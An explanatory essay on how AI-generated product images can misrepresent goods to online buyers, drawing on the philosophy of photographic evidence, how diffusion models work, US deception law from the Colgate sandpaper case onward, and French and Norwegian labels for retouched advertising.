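# When generated product images misrepresent physical goods to buyers

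## What a product picture tells a buyer

A product image is a picture that a seller presents to buyers as showing the goods for sale. Online shoppers rely on the picture for much of what they would learn in a shop by handling the goods. For most of the history of online retail, sellers made these pictures by photographing physical objects. Image generators are AI models that create or edit pictures using text, other pictures, or both. They now let a seller make a convincing picture of an object that differs from the goods in stock or does not exist.

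In one well-documented case, sellers on Facebook, Amazon and elsewhere offered "crystal" coffee mugs that looked like carved amethyst and rose quartz, in blue, green and pink. For its shopping guide *Don't Get Scammed! Tips For Spotting AI-Generated Fake Products Online*, the investigative group Bellingcat gathered photographs that buyers had posted under one Facebook advertisement. The mugs in the photographs looked little like the ones advertised. The Daily Dot described one buyer who unpacked a mug and found plastic resin and "a really bad paint job". The shop's pictures had apparently come from an image generator, and other sellers on Amazon and Etsy used identical ones.

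When Bellingcat inspected the mug picture closely, it found crystal lines that did not meet, a smudge in the middle and a rim that faded into nothing. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at Berkeley, told Ma and Wong in *More online sellers are using AI-generated images* that any flaw a buyer could look for would disappear within months. Fake shops have also become harder to spot. Matarese and Hanford-Ostmann (2026), in *Woman orders $66 gown online. What arrived was 'unwearable'*, recalled that misspellings and dead links used to give such sites away, and blamed AI for the change.

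### What buyers read off a picture

In usability tests by Baymard, a firm that studies online shops, 56 per cent of participants started on a product page by exploring the images (Scott, 2020, *25% of E-Commerce Sites Don’t Have Product Images with Sufficient Resolution*). In earlier Baymard tests, 42 per cent of users tried to work out a product's size from its pictures (Holst, 2017). Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), who build image-generation software at Alibaba, write in *CommerceGen-Studio* that shoppers viewing search results judge relevance almost entirely from the image and the product title.

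A product picture shows outline and proportion well. It shows colour less reliably, because colour varies with the lighting and the buyer's screen. Buyers have to guess the material and finish from how the surface reflects light, and paint can produce much the same look as glass, wool or stone. Bellingcat found a cat-shaped "stained glass" lamp on Walmart, Amazon and eBay for under 23 US dollars, and some customers who ordered it received cheap plastic with airbrushed colour. A picture hardly shows size unless something of known size stands beside the goods.

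A listing's text could fill these gaps, but some sellers seem to count on buyers not reading it. An eBay seller used pictures that made animal ornaments look fully three-dimensional, but described them as two-dimensional in the full title. A Reddit user who bought similar ornaments received acrylic discs with a printed image. Some mug sellers described their mugs as "crystal-like" or "mineral-inspired". Bellingcat thinks such wording may protect sellers, because buyers who relied on the picture alone could find it harder to get redress.

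### How a camera ties a picture to an object

Philosophers have explained why a photograph deserves more trust than a drawing. Abell, in *The Epistemic Value of Photographs*, observes that people pore over eBay photographs for flaws that a hand-drawn picture would leave out, by accident or on purpose. A camera records a scratch on a chair even if the seller hasn't seen it, while a drawing includes the scratch only if the person drawing noticed it and chose to show it.

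Abell adopts a counterfactual definition from the philosophers Jonathan Cohen and Aaron Meskin: a feature of a picture carries information about a property of an object if and only if the picture would have lacked that feature if the object had lacked that property. *On The Epistemic Value of Photographs* recounts an example about a family portrait. If your ancestor had smiled instead of frowning, the photograph would have looked different, regardless of what the photographer believed or intended. Magnus (2023), in *Generative AI and photographic transparency*, cites an account on which each pixel in a digital photograph correlates individually with properties of the light that the lens let in.

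Abell grades pictures on two scales. Reliability is how dependably the process of making a picture ties what it depicts to what was in front of the lens. Richness is how many of the object's features the picture shows. Both can vary by type of feature. A black-and-white photograph, for example, is rich in information about shape but not colour. For each feature, a buyer can ask whether it would have looked different in the picture if the goods had been different. The purple facets in the picture of the crystal mug would have looked the same even if the mug had been different.

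### How an image generator works

An image generator makes pictures using what it learned from existing images, rather than capturing an object through a lens. Many current generators are diffusion models, and *Salient Object-Aware Background Generation using Text-Guided Diffusion Models* (Eshratifar, Soares and colleagues, 2024) describes how they are trained. Developers add random noise to a captioned picture in steps until almost nothing but noise remains, then train a network to predict the noise in a noisy version. Training reduces the average of ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, c, t)‖², where ε is the noise that the developers added, x_t the picture after t steps of noise, c the caption and ε_θ the network's prediction. For its own generator, Pinterest started with more than 17 billion pairs of text and image and kept 2.6 billion after filtering, according to *Pinterest Canvas* (Wang, Yang and colleagues,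 2026).

To make a new picture, the software begins with pure noise, asks the network for an estimate of the noise in it, removes some, and repeats until a picture remains. The user's text steers each estimate. The result reflects what was common in the training pictures: how wool tends to look under lamplight, how quartz tends to catch the sun. (Other generators use the autoregressive method, building a picture up piece by piece much as language models build text. The pixels come from the model either way.)

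An image generator starts from random noise, so the same prompt produces a somewhat different object on every run. Bellingcat found an Etsy listing for a toy Highland cow crochet pattern, and the listing's pictures showed cows with different horns, hooves and scarves. The seller confirmed in reply to complaints that an AI had made the pictures.

Compression also affects how accurately a generated image shows a product. Stable Diffusion, a widely used model, compresses a picture of 512 by 512 pixels into a grid of 64 by 64 cells with four numbers in each, about one forty-eighth as many values as the original. A decoder then turns the finished grid back into pixels. Details such as fine stitching and small print tend to degrade in this process, and the decoder fills them in from what it learned in training.

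Older tools handled image editing and image generation separately. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) describes a single model that edits a reference picture if the user supplies one and otherwise generates an image from text. *WeLM-Image* (2026) describes one that can also combine several references. A seller can therefore switch from editing a photograph of real stock to generating a picture of an invented object by leaving out the attachment.

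### Five ways to make the picture

Suppose a seller has one hand-knitted lampshade. It is cream wool, thirty centimetres across, with eight raised cables running from top to hem and a dropped stitch near the seam.

In a plain photograph of the knitted shade, every pixel that shows the shade comes from light it reflected. A buyer can count the cables and, if the file is sharp enough, find the dropped stitch. Often the file isn't sharp enough. Scott reported that a quarter of the shopping sites in Baymard's benchmark offered too little resolution or zoom for a proper look. The seller also chooses the angle and may turn the dropped stitch out of view. Abell allows for choices like these. Cropping a print or darkening part of it affects what the photograph depicts, but the photograph still depends on the object.

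A **retouched photograph** is a photograph of something real that someone altered afterwards. Suppose a seller brightens the whole frame and copies neighbouring stitches over a dropped one. The brightened areas are still tied to the product, since a grey shade would still have come out greyer than a cream one. The copied patch is not, because it would look the same whether or not there was a hole beneath it. Abell makes this point about painted-over photographs, which are no longer purely photographic. The seller can make both edits with ordinary editing software, without any AI model. If the seller has an image generator fill the patch, the picture becomes a generated image, a term that covers pictures whose content came wholly or partly from a generator.

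Pinterest offers advertisers a tool that puts a real product on a generated background. Wang and colleagues describe how it works. Software finds the outline of the product in a photograph and blanks out everything else. A model trained to rebuild scenes around such cut-outs then generates new surroundings. Finally, the software pastes the product's original pixels back on top, because any change to the product could make for "a potentially misleading advertisement".

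Eshratifar and colleagues found that ordinary fill-in models often extend objects past their outlines, which is why the pasting is used. They call this fault object expansion. In their examples, tables grew longer legs and a bench turned into a bed. Their method cut the expansion to less than a third, on average, of what the ordinary models produced. Even with pasting, human raters found product defects in 16 per cent of Pinterest's test pictures.

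When a photograph of a knitted lamp shade is placed on a generated background, the picture still shows the shade's eight cables and dropped stitch accurately, but it can mislead buyers about size. The model adds an armchair at whatever scale looks plausible, so buyers who compare the two may mistake a thirty-centimetre shade for a fifty-centimetre one. Magnus makes a related point about a photograph of a funny hat pasted onto a photograph of Abraham Lincoln. Each part still records something real, but the combination does not. In the lamp shade picture, only the shade does, because the armchair and the rest of the background never existed.

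**A product redrawn from a reference photograph.** Sometimes the seller wants to show the knitted lampshade from below, lit, at dusk, which pasting in the original photograph cannot do. Wang and colleagues note that placing a product in a scene often means changing its pose, whereas background work requires the product to stay exactly as it was. The model therefore uses a compressed form of the photograph as a reference and generates every pixel afresh, including those of the shade. A blue shade would very probably still come out blue, but finer features are less reliable. The number of cables in the knit may change, and the dropped stitch is likely to disappear because knitted things in pictures seldom have one. The model has to generate the side that faced away from the camera, and the way the bulb glows through the wool, without evidence from the photograph.

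Khanna, Yadav and Singh (2026), in *ProductConsistency*, list altered shapes and colours, garbled or added text, and inconsistent branding as common faults of such redrawing. The generator's settings also affect how closely the image matches the product. Generators usually compare their estimate with and without the user's instructions and exaggerate the difference. Wang and colleagues found that dropping only the text for this comparison makes the image follow the instructions more closely, while dropping both the text and the reference picture preserves the reference better. Sellers using a listing tool normally don't make that choice. Xu and colleagues, whose system at Alibaba produces millions of main product images a day from plain product shots, require colour, texture, quantity and viewpoint to stay unchanged, and warn that a single wrong digit in the added text may mislead a buyer.

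A seller can generate a product image from text alone, for example by typing a line about a cream, cable-knit wool lamp shade in warm light. No part of the image comes from a real shade, and the seller need not own one. The cables look the way they usually do in pictures, and the shade may be impossible to knit. In an image of a crocheted cow that Bellingcat examined, the strands did not match the yarn that people normally crochet with.

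Magnus points out that a generated portrait of Lincoln does depend indirectly on Lincoln, because the training pictures include photographs of him. If he had lost his nose as a boy, the portrait would probably lack it too. By the same reasoning, a text-generated picture of a famous, much-photographed shoe might carry some real information about that model. It could carry none about the wear on a second-hand pair, and a one-off lamp shade does not appear in the training data at all. Magnus adds that text also introduces errors that come from wording rather than appearance. A request for an orange colour scheme can produce pictures of the fruit, and a request for a lamp shade with cables might produce electrical flex.

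### Origin and correspondence

These kinds classify pictures by origin, meaning how they were made. A buyer mainly wants to know whether the parcel will contain what the picture shows. This match between image and delivered item is called correspondence. Origin doesn't determine it, since a generated image can show the item accurately and a photograph can misrepresent it.

A generated image can be accurate. The seller of the lamp shade could generate twenty versions, compare each with the actual shade, and keep the one with eight cables and the right cream color. But the process doesn't guarantee a match, so the buyer depends on the seller's care and honesty, much as with a drawing.

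An unedited photograph can mislead a buyer just as badly. The seller might photograph a designer's hand-knitted shade and send a machine-made copy. Abell distinguishes a picture's internal object, which is what it depicts, from its external object, which is the actual thing that caused it to look as it does. In Abell's example, if the photographs of the first moon landing had come from a Hollywood studio, they would still be good photographs but poor evidence of a moon landing. A product listing adds another step, because the item photographed may not be the item in the parcel, and the photograph can't show whether it is. The British consumer group Which? bought 34 cosmetics from third-party sellers on Amazon, eBay, TikTok Shop and Vinted, all advertised under well-known brand names, and judged that at least two thirds might be counterfeit. Even a flawless photograph of the genuine product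 would not have shown buyers whether they would receive a counterfeit.

In *From Product-Centred Retrieval to Experience-Led Commerce*, Khan, Habiba and Khan (2026) treat the origin of the picture, the sample it shows, the current listing, the seller and the delivered item as different things, each needing its own evidence. They therefore argue that an origin label (a notice or machine-readable mark that tells people how an image was made) cannot by itself establish that the goods match the picture.

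Once a product arrives, a buyer can check whether it matches the picture more easily than whether the picture was AI-generated. One man who ordered a quilted jacket through an Instagram advertisement could see that the quilting on the one he received was only printed on. He had a doctorate in AI image generation and suspected that the picture was generated because the zipper looked squiggly. Neither he nor Ma and Wong, who reported the case for American public radio, could establish that it was, and the company did not reply.

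How a picture was made still matters. A real photograph at least shows that some such object existed, so a buyer who mistakes a generated image for a photograph will trust it too much. Abell describes the same mistake with photorealist paintings. Generated images are also easier to make. 404 Media's *Scammers Sell Seeds for Exotic AI-Generated Flowers That Don’t Exist* reports on sellers who advertise seeds with pictures of leaves shaped like birds and cat heads. This fraud is older than image generators, but the ease of making such pictures has spread it across eBay, Amazon and Etsy.

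### The legal ideas and the parties

Consumer law in many countries forbids commercial statements, pictures or omissions that are likely to deceive an ordinary buyer about something that affects the decision to buy. Authorities generally look at the effect on the buyer, so a seller who meant no harm can still break the rule. A false picture at the top of a page can still break the rule even if a line far down the page gives the correct information.

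Material information is what an ordinary buyer needs to choose sensibly. Omitting or burying it can mislead as much as a false statement. If an ornament is flat, that is clearly material. It is much harder to say whether the use of an image generator is material when the goods match the picture, and legal systems differ on this.

Under the law of sale, a seller who describes goods, in words or by a picture, generally has a duty to supply goods that match the description. A buyer who receives something else can claim a remedy such as a replacement or a refund, without having to show that anyone meant to deceive. The outcome can depend heavily on what counts as the description, so a seller has a reason to write "crystal-like" rather than "crystal".

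Several parties may be involved in a false picture. The maker of the generator trains the model, as Google did with Nano Banana. The provider of the listing tool builds a model into software that sellers use. The seller chooses the picture and is responsible for the goods. Usually only the seller can compare the two, but a seller who passes orders on to a distant factory may never have seen the product or the camera used to photograph it. The marketplace, a platform on which independent sellers list goods, decides how prominently to display the listing. The buyer pays for the product and is normally the one who discovers the mismatch.

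One company can fill several of these roles. Alibaba trained the model behind its main-image system, runs the tool and owns the marketplace Taobao. In an Amazon experiment, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon AI Tool Offers Merchants' Products Without Their Consent* (2026), an AI tool copied the product listings of Sarah Burzio, who runs a stationery business and does not sell on Amazon. Amazon then placed orders with her on its customers' behalf. Burzio was glad of the extra sales at first, but people began to complain about listings she had not written.

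## The sandpaper shaving advertisement and United States law

The leading American decision on simulated pictures in advertising concerns a shaving cream. Judge Aldrich (1963) recounted in *Colgate-Palmolive Company v. Federal Trade Commission* that Colgate-Palmolive ran a series of television commercials for the cream, Rapid Shave, in 1959 at the suggestion of its advertising agency, Ted Bates & Company. An announcer promised to prove the cream's moisturizing power. Someone spread it on what looked like tough, dry sandpaper, and a razor immediately shaved the surface clean.

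The surface shaved in the advertisement was plexiglass covered with sand. The U.S. Supreme Court set out evidence in *Federal Trade Commission v. Colgate-Palmolive Co* (1965) that real sandpaper of the kind imitated needed about 80 minutes of soaking before a razor could shave it. Colgate answered that the cream did shave sandpaper, and that the company had used a substitute because real sandpaper looked like plain coloured paper on television. In a statement quoted in the Museum of Hoaxes' *The Sandpaper Test*, Colgate said its device had shown the action "in a manner consistent with actual performance", which is hard to reconcile with the soaking time.

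The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which regulates advertising nationally, had only recently turned to television commercials. *Razzmatazz Is Okay, But Hocus-Pocus Is OUT!* reports FTC officials as saying that complaints about deceptive television advertising rose from about 20 a month to about 1,000 after the quiz-show scandal of 1958. Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". An FTC hearing examiner dismissed the Colgate case because he thought neither the soaking time nor the plexiglass would matter to buyers. The commissioners reversed him in 1961, finding that Colgate had misrepresented how fast the cream worked and that hiding the plexiglass was a separate deception. Colgate eventually conceded that it had misrepresented the cream's speed, so the Supreme Court had to decide only whether hiding the plexiglass was deceptive.

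### Why a true claim did not save the advertisement

The FTC's first order seemed to ban all undisclosed props in commercials. Its lawyer weakened the FTC's case on appeal by arguing that a celebrity who praised an iced tea while drinking something else would be deceiving viewers. The appeals court set the order aside. The FTC then wrote a narrower order, limited to tests, experiments and demonstrations that an advertiser presents as actual proof of a claim. The court refused to enforce that one too, because it saw no deceit as long as the advertisement portrayed the product's performance accurately.

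The Supreme Court reversed. It accepted the FTC's finding that the commercials made three claims: that Rapid Shave could shave sandpaper, that an experiment had confirmed this, and that viewers were seeing the experiment for themselves. The Court assumed that the first two claims were true but still found a material deception, because viewers were not watching the experiment.

Colgate and Bates had argued that buyers care whether the product will perform as shown, not how the advertiser filmed it. The Court replied that a seller may not misrepresent any fact that materially induces a purchase, and it pointed to older cases in which the goods themselves were sound. A seller breaks the law by inventing a higher "usual" price, even if the goods are worth what the buyer pays, or by hiding the fact that goods are reprocessed, even if they are as good as new. Sellers may not use a falsehood to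 get around such preferences, even if they find them irrational, and the Court treated the wish to see proof of a claim the same way. It also compared the sandpaper test to a fake testimonial, because in both the seller tells buyers that they can rely on something other than his word.

The Court also rejected Colgate's argument about the camera, holding that if television could not show the test truthfully, Colgate had to advertise without it. A seller of black velvet could make the same argument today for using a generated image, because the fabric's pile tends to vanish in photographs. The 1965 ruling would apply to that image too if it served as proof.

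### Mashed potatoes as scenery and as proof

The appeals court had asked how the sandpaper commercial differed from one that praised ice cream while showing a scoop of mashed potatoes. The Supreme Court found the question easy to answer. If the commercial only shows happy actors eating mashed potatoes that look like ice cream, the advertiser is not using the potatoes as evidence. But if it focuses on the scoop and invites viewers to see the ice cream's rich texture and full colour for themselves, perhaps next to a rival's, the advertiser is using the potatoes as proof, as Colgate did with its prop. Sellers may therefore use undisclosed props in commercials that rely mainly on the seller's word, but they risk deceiving viewers if they present a prop as visual proof of a claim.

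Justice Harlan, joined by Justice Stewart, dissented in part. He thought the test should be whether the picture on the screen accurately represented the product and the claims made for it, whereas the majority focused on what happened in the studio. On television at the time, a white towel looked dingy grey and a blue one looked sparkling white, so filming the real object could give a false impression that a prop could correct. If a viewer could buy a can of Rapid Shave and repeat at home what he had seen, Harlan saw no legally significant deception.

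Applied to product images, Harlan's test would depend only on whether the picture matches the product. Under the majority's rule, how the picture was made can also matter, but only if the seller offers it as proof. Harlan's approach is simpler and suits a regulator who can buy the product and test it. It protects the viewer at home less, because he has only the advertiser's assurance that the simulation is accurate, and the demonstration was meant to spare him from relying on that assurance.

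### Marbles in the soup

Colgate's use of plexiglass would have been unlawful even if the cream had worked instantly. The Campbell Soup case of 1970 involved a more familiar wrong, a picture that made the product look better than it was. According to the complaint in the FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Decisions* (1970), Campbell and its agency put clear glass marbles in the bottom of the bowl before photographing the soup, which kept the vegetables and other solids from sinking. This made the soup appear to contain more of them than it did.

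The advertisement used a real photograph of real soup, and the commissioners noted that the case did not involve an affirmative misstatement of fact, but they still called the marbles a deception. Campbell could have made a version of Colgate's camera argument, since the solids sink out of sight and make an untouched bowl look thin. No court heard that argument because the company and its agency settled without admitting that they had broken the law.

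The settlement order barred Campbell from presenting any test, demonstration or other "evidence" that appeared to prove a material feature of its food but did not actually prove it. Each violation carried a penalty of up to $5,000. A group of law students, Students Opposing Unfair Practices, wanted future Campbell advertisements to tell the public that the old ones had been challenged. Most commissioners thought a press release was enough and that the agency had better uses for its resources. Commissioner Elman wanted evidence on whether the false impression lingered. He called the alleged conduct an egregious violation, coming years after the Supreme Court had outlawed the practice.

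In both cases the FTC treated the advertising agency more leniently than its client. Bates and the agency for Campbell could each avoid liability under the FTC's orders by showing that it neither knew nor had reason to know that the proof was false. A company that supplies an image-generation tool to sellers might ask for similar treatment.

Advertisers adapted by moving from showing tests on screen to merely citing tests and surveys, which the FTC began to police in the early 1970s, according to *FTC Order Provisions* (1987), in the Pepperdine Law Review. Staged demonstrations continued, though. Hasbro paid $175,000 under a 1993 agreement over advertisements that used tricks to make toys seem to do more than they could, and $280,000 in 1996 for violating the agreement, according to the National Council on Economic Education's *Deceptive Advertising* (2006).

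### The FTC's test for deception

The FTC's current test comes from a policy statement that the FTC (1983) sent to Congress, and the FTC (2016) later restated it in the same terms. It has three elements:

- There is a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead. Nobody need actually have been misled.
- It would mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances.
- It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what consumers choose or do.

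The FTC judges an advertisement by the overall impression it leaves. If reasonable buyers could read it in two ways and one is false, the seller is liable for the false reading. Accurate text elsewhere in the advertisement, including fine print, may not be enough to correct a false headline or picture. A seller who uses deception to attract a buyer may break the law even if the buyer learns the truth before paying. Online shoppers usually see a listing's picture first, in search results, and the full description later, if at all. The eBay seller of flat animal ornaments therefore could not safely rely on the full title.

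Materiality is often easy to show because the FTC presumes it for express claims and for implied claims the seller meant to make. Depending on the facts, the FTC also presumes it for information about a product's central characteristics.

Some of the same policies favour sellers. The FTC generally doesn't pursue subjective claims, such as those about taste, feel, appearance or smell. It also examines cases closely before suing over cheap, frequently bought goods that consumers can easily evaluate, because it assumes sellers want repeat custom. A resin mug advertised as crystal is cheap and easy to judge once it arrives, but that assumption largely fails if the shop plans to disappear next month.

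### Three generated images

Suppose a seller photographs a real frying pan and has an image generator put a kitchen behind it. The kitchen is scenery, like the mashed potatoes in the actors' bowls, because it isn't for sale and the seller isn't using it to prove anything about the pan. It can still mislead buyers. A stove drawn at the wrong scale can mislead them about the pan's size, and if the generator draws an induction hob, a reasonable buyer may conclude that the pan works on one. If the seller adds a generated egg sliding off the pan, the picture becomes a demonstration, offered as proof that food doesn't stick to it.

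A generated close-up of a fabric's weave is harder to judge when it happens to match the cloth. If the picture shows a dense twill and the buyer receives a loose plain weave, the seller has misrepresented the cloth, and showing this requires no comparison with the plexiglass or the marbles. If the picture matches, Harlan would allow it. Under the majority's approach, the outcome depends on whether the seller offers the close-up as proof, and arguably he does. Sellers include close-ups so that buyers can inspect the goods, much as the ice cream advertiser might invite viewers to study the texture. A buyer who takes the picture for a photograph believes that the threads she sees were photographed, when she has only the seller's word for them.

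The seller could reply that a close-up is not obviously a "test, experiment or demonstration", the key phrase in the Colgate order. The word "evidence" in Campbell's order fits a close-up better, however. He might also cite the FTC's reluctance to pursue claims about appearance and feel. That reply seems weaker, since anyone with a magnifying glass can count threads per centimetre, whereas softness is largely a matter of opinion.

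A generated video of a stain remover cleaning wine off a white shirt is very closely analogous to the Colgate advertisement. Colgate would apply even if the seller had run the same test with the same result, because the Court assumed a successful experiment and still found deception. If anything, the facts are worse for the seller. Colgate's razor did scrape sand off a surface, while the cloth, wine and cleaning fluid in the generated video never existed. A prominent notice that the demonstration is simulated would correct the false impression that viewers are watching a real test, but the advertisement would still be deceptive if the product did not remove the stain.

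The main uncertainty is what buyers infer from an ordinary listing picture. The finding against Colgate rested on commercials in which an announcer promised proof, and a still picture on a shopping site usually comes with no such promise. The Supreme Court did not require the FTC to survey viewers before finding that the commercials tended to mislead, but the FTC's own policy is to seek outside evidence for some implied claims. If most shoppers come to assume that listing pictures are generated, a seller can argue that no reasonable person takes a close-up as proof, and the case against each fake picture would become weaker as fakes became more common. The Court also did not have to consider a picture that is only partly evidence, such as the lampshade redrawn from a reference photograph.

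### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

As of early December 2026, neither the FTC nor any state appears to have brought a case in 2025 or 2026 over a generated picture of goods. The FTC's recent AI cases mostly concern what companies say about AI. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) says the agency has cut back on enforcement over what AI products can do but still pursues companies that lie about it. DLA Piper's *FTC resolves another case involving "AI-washing"* (2026) describes the January settlement with a company called Growth Cave as one such case. In August the FTC (2026) finalized orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000. The agency alleged that they had falsely claimed to offer an AI-powered marketing service.

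The FTC has also pursued large online retailers, but for other reasons. Shein agreed in November 2026 to pay $100 million. The charges listed by Newsroom America concern obstructed complaints, broken shipping promises, suppressed reviews and supply chains. The FTC and 22 states are suing Amazon over the prices it charged for search advertising, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Joins FTC in Filing Lawsuit Against Amazon* (2026).

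States have begun to use consumer law against the maker of an image generator. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports that Virginia and Oregon sued several of Elon Musk's companies in November 2026, arguing that the companies harmed consumers by launching the chatbot Grok without proper safeguards. Those suits concern sexualized pictures of people, and New York's law on synthetic performers covers generated people in advertisements, not generated goods. A state that brought a similar suit over generated images that misrepresent goods would face questions about product liability and, if it sued a marketplace, about platform immunity.

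The lack of cases doesn't mean that the FTC would need a new law. The "crystal" mug seems to meet all three elements of the 1983 test, whatever software made the picture. Finding the seller and collecting a penalty may be harder than proving the deception. Meanwhile, the FTC's *Are ads on social media vetted or checked for scams?* (2026) uses the example of a half-price designer bag to warn shoppers that platforms don't always vet advertisements or advertisers thoroughly.

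## France and Norway's labels for retouched advertising

France and Norway require advertisers to put a notice on certain retouched pictures of people, even if the picture would mislead nobody about the goods. Under American law, by contrast, a regulator has to decide for each advertisement whether the picture deceives buyers. The French and Norwegian notices are origin labels. Viewers learn from them that someone altered the body in the picture, but not whether the dress on that body looks like the one being sold.

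Israel passed the first such law in 2012, requiring a warning covering seven per cent of any picture retouched to make a model look thinner. Magazines mostly ignored the law, and breaches carried no penalty, according to the Norwegian government's *Endringer i markedsføringsloven mv. (merking av retusjert reklame)*, the 2021 bill that led to Norway's label.

### France's notice on photographs of models

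The French rule comes from a health law of January 2016 and took effect on 1 October 2017. It is Article L2133-2 of the Public Health Code, which French Business Law reproduces under the title *Article L2133-2*. Commercial photographs of models (as defined in the Labour Code) must carry the words "Photographie retouchée" (retouched photograph) if someone has used image-processing software to slim or thicken the model's figure. The fine for omitting these words is €37,500, and it can rise to 30 per cent of what the advertiser spent on the advertising.

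The French rule covers only changes made to a model's figure with software. An advertiser can smooth her cheek or change her hair without a notice, as the Norwegian government observed when it studied the law. The rule also requires no notice when a stylist pads her hips before the photograph is taken, although this changes her outline as much as retouching would.

French Business Law's *Article R2133-4 of the French Public Health Code* applies the rule to posters, online communication, the press, advertising mail and printed advertisements. French Business Law's *Article R2133-5 of the French Public Health Code* requires the notice to be accessible, easy to read and clearly separate from the advertising message. Otherwise, its presentation follows the advertising industry's own rules of good practice.

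French advertisers must label retouched photographs themselves, as Osborne Clarke's *1 October 2017 advertisers must include label identifying retouched photographs* (2017) explains. They often buy their photographs and may not know whether the images were retouched. Vallat, in *New Fashion Law*, describes a duty to check whether software has altered a person's figure in photographs that the advertiser buys, directly or through suppliers. Colgate's advertising agency, by contrast, could plead reasonable ignorance.

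The French National Assembly rejected a broader rule, which Boyer, Decool and colleagues proposed in *Amendement No 1935*. It would have required a notice on advertising photographs of any person whose bodily appearance had been changed with software, with a fine of up to half the cost. The wording that became law matches another amendment on the Assembly's website, which covers only models and only changes that slim or thicken the figure.

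### Edited and virtual images from influencers

In June 2023 France added separate rules for influencers. The Journal officiel's *LOI no 2023-451 du 9 juin 2023* (2023) defines them as people or companies who are paid to use their standing with an audience to promote something online. According to Vie publique, a French public information site, influencers had to label pictures or videos of a face or figure "images retouchées" if they had altered them, for example with a filter, and "images virtuelles" if artificial intelligence had produced them. The stated aim was to protect the youngest viewers. The law firm De Gaulle Fleurance wrote that the label for edited images had to appear clearly on the image or video itself.

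The government rewrote these rules in November 2024 to bring them into line with EU law, as the Assemblée nationale's record of how the law was applied notes. The new text is in the Official Journal of the French Republic's *Order No 2024-978 of 6 November 2024* (2024). It keeps both notices:

- "Edited images" (the official translation of "images retouchées") must accompany content whose pictures someone has processed, by any method, to slim or thicken a figure or to alter the appearance of a face.
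- "Virtual images" must accompany content whose pictures someone has produced with any artificial intelligence process to represent a face or figure.

The order made the wording more flexible by letting influencers replace the notices with an equivalent term that suits the format. The notices must be clear, legible and comprehensible on any medium. The order also exempts influencers established in another country of the European Economic Area (the EU states plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), unless the French authorities go through a special procedure under the EU's e-commerce directive. An influencer who posts to French followers from Dubai must therefore include a notice, but one who posts from Brussels normally doesn't have to. Breaking the rule can bring a year in prison and a fine of €4,500.

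These rules go further than the 2017 one because they cover faces and generated people, but they still apply only to images of people. If an influencer promotes the "crystal" mug with a generated picture of it on a shelf, they require neither notice. Adding a generated hand around the handle probably wouldn't change this, since a hand is neither a face nor, in ordinary language, a figure.

The order also distinguishes between an influencer hiding that a post is advertising, which is a misleading commercial practice under the Consumer Code, and leaving off the notice about an edited face, which is a separate offence with its own penalty. To prove the second offence, a prosecutor need not show that the picture affected anyone's decision to buy.

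### Norway's mark

Norway's rule covers more kinds of retouching than France's, and the authorities have explained it in much more detail. Since 1 July 2022, Section 2 of the Marketing Control Act has required a standard mark on advertising in which retouching or other manipulation has altered a person's body shape, size or skin. The Norwegian Consumer Authority, which enforces the Act, has published a guideline that explains what "shape", "size" and "skin" mean.

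Changes to shape include a narrower jaw, a smaller nose, longer legs, straighter teeth and a hairline moved forward. Changes to size include larger lips, muscles, eyes or eyelashes, and smaller feet. Changes to skin include those to wrinkles, freckles, scars and body hair, as well as a deeper tan. Advertisers need the mark even for tiny changes, whether or not they are flattering, such as removing or adding a single pimple.

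An advertiser can whiten a model's teeth or turn her hair red without adding a mark, because teeth and hair are not skin. Lips count as skin, so changing their colour requires a mark.

Anything done to the person before the photograph is exempt, including make-up, cosmetic surgery and flattering light. Advertisers also don't need the mark to remove a crumb from a chin, adjust the brightness or contrast of the whole picture, edit buildings and scenery, delete a person entirely, or exaggerate a body for an obvious joke. Some of these exemptions have limits. For example, an advertiser may need the mark if a change in overall contrast is extensive enough to create pressure about how bodies should look.

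Norway's mark carries words meaning "retouched person advertisement". It must cover about seven per cent of the image, contrast with the background and sit in the upper left corner, below any username, unless another compulsory label is already there. On a square picture, a square mark of that size would be just over a quarter as wide as the picture. In a film, the mark must stay on screen throughout, even when the retouched person is off screen. The rule applies to online shops, product packaging, thumbnails, stock images, posters and social media.

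The Norwegian government's first proposal covered the torso, arms and legs but not the head, partly to avoid having to work out whether a smooth face came from software, make-up or botox. Several public bodies and youth groups objected. The Norwegian Media Authority pointed out that nobody can tell by looking whether slim arms are natural either. The Consumer Authority noted that many more young people have small facial treatments, such as lip injections, than major operations on the body. The government agreed to include the face. It still planned to exempt hairstyles, because people restyle their hair every day, but the guideline now lists added hair volume among the changes that need a mark.

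Both the advertiser and whoever creates the advertisement must comply. An influencer counts as a creator if she takes payment or free products to show a company's goods, and as an advertiser if she promotes her own business. A Norwegian shop that uses a foreign brand's pictures must assess them itself. A foreign advertiser must use the mark if it aims the advertisement at Norwegian consumers.

The Norwegian government had wanted editors and others who pass on retouched advertisements to share the duty to mark them, but it dropped the idea after newspapers objected. The newspaper group Amedia said that exchanges sell much of the advertising space on its websites by automatic auction, in about a millisecond, while the page loads. It put this market at 400 to 500 million kroner a year in Norway and said that a newspaper could not influence whether the pictures were retouched. The Consumer Authority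 can still act against those who contribute to a breach, including agencies, broadcasters, publishers and company directors. It expects them to label or remove an unmarked advertisement once they know about it.

If the authority suspects retouching, the person responsible for the mark has to prove there was none. The authority therefore advises advertisers to keep their original files. It can impose a penalty for a past breach or to secure future compliance, and the company can appeal to the Market Council.

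This reversal of the burden of proof might also suit pictures of goods, because the seller usually knows how the picture was made and the buyer doesn't. A seller who generated the picture from text would have no original photograph to hand over. An inspector could instead ask for the item and compare it with the picture, which would be a far better check than examining any file.

### Why the labels stop at the body

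France and Norway wrote their rules to address retouched bodies in advertising, not to help people choose goods. CMS's *La mention « photographie retouchée » obligatoire à partir du 1er octobre 2017* explains that the French notice was meant to inform the public when retouching has changed a model's body. An earlier text on the Assemblée nationale's site shows that French legislators had considered putting the rule in the Consumer Code, as a sanction on a commercial practice, but its author thought this was not entirely appropriate. In Norway, the members of parliament who asked for the law cited an estimate that about 70,000 children and young people had mental disorders that needed treatment, and named pressure about bodies as a major cause.

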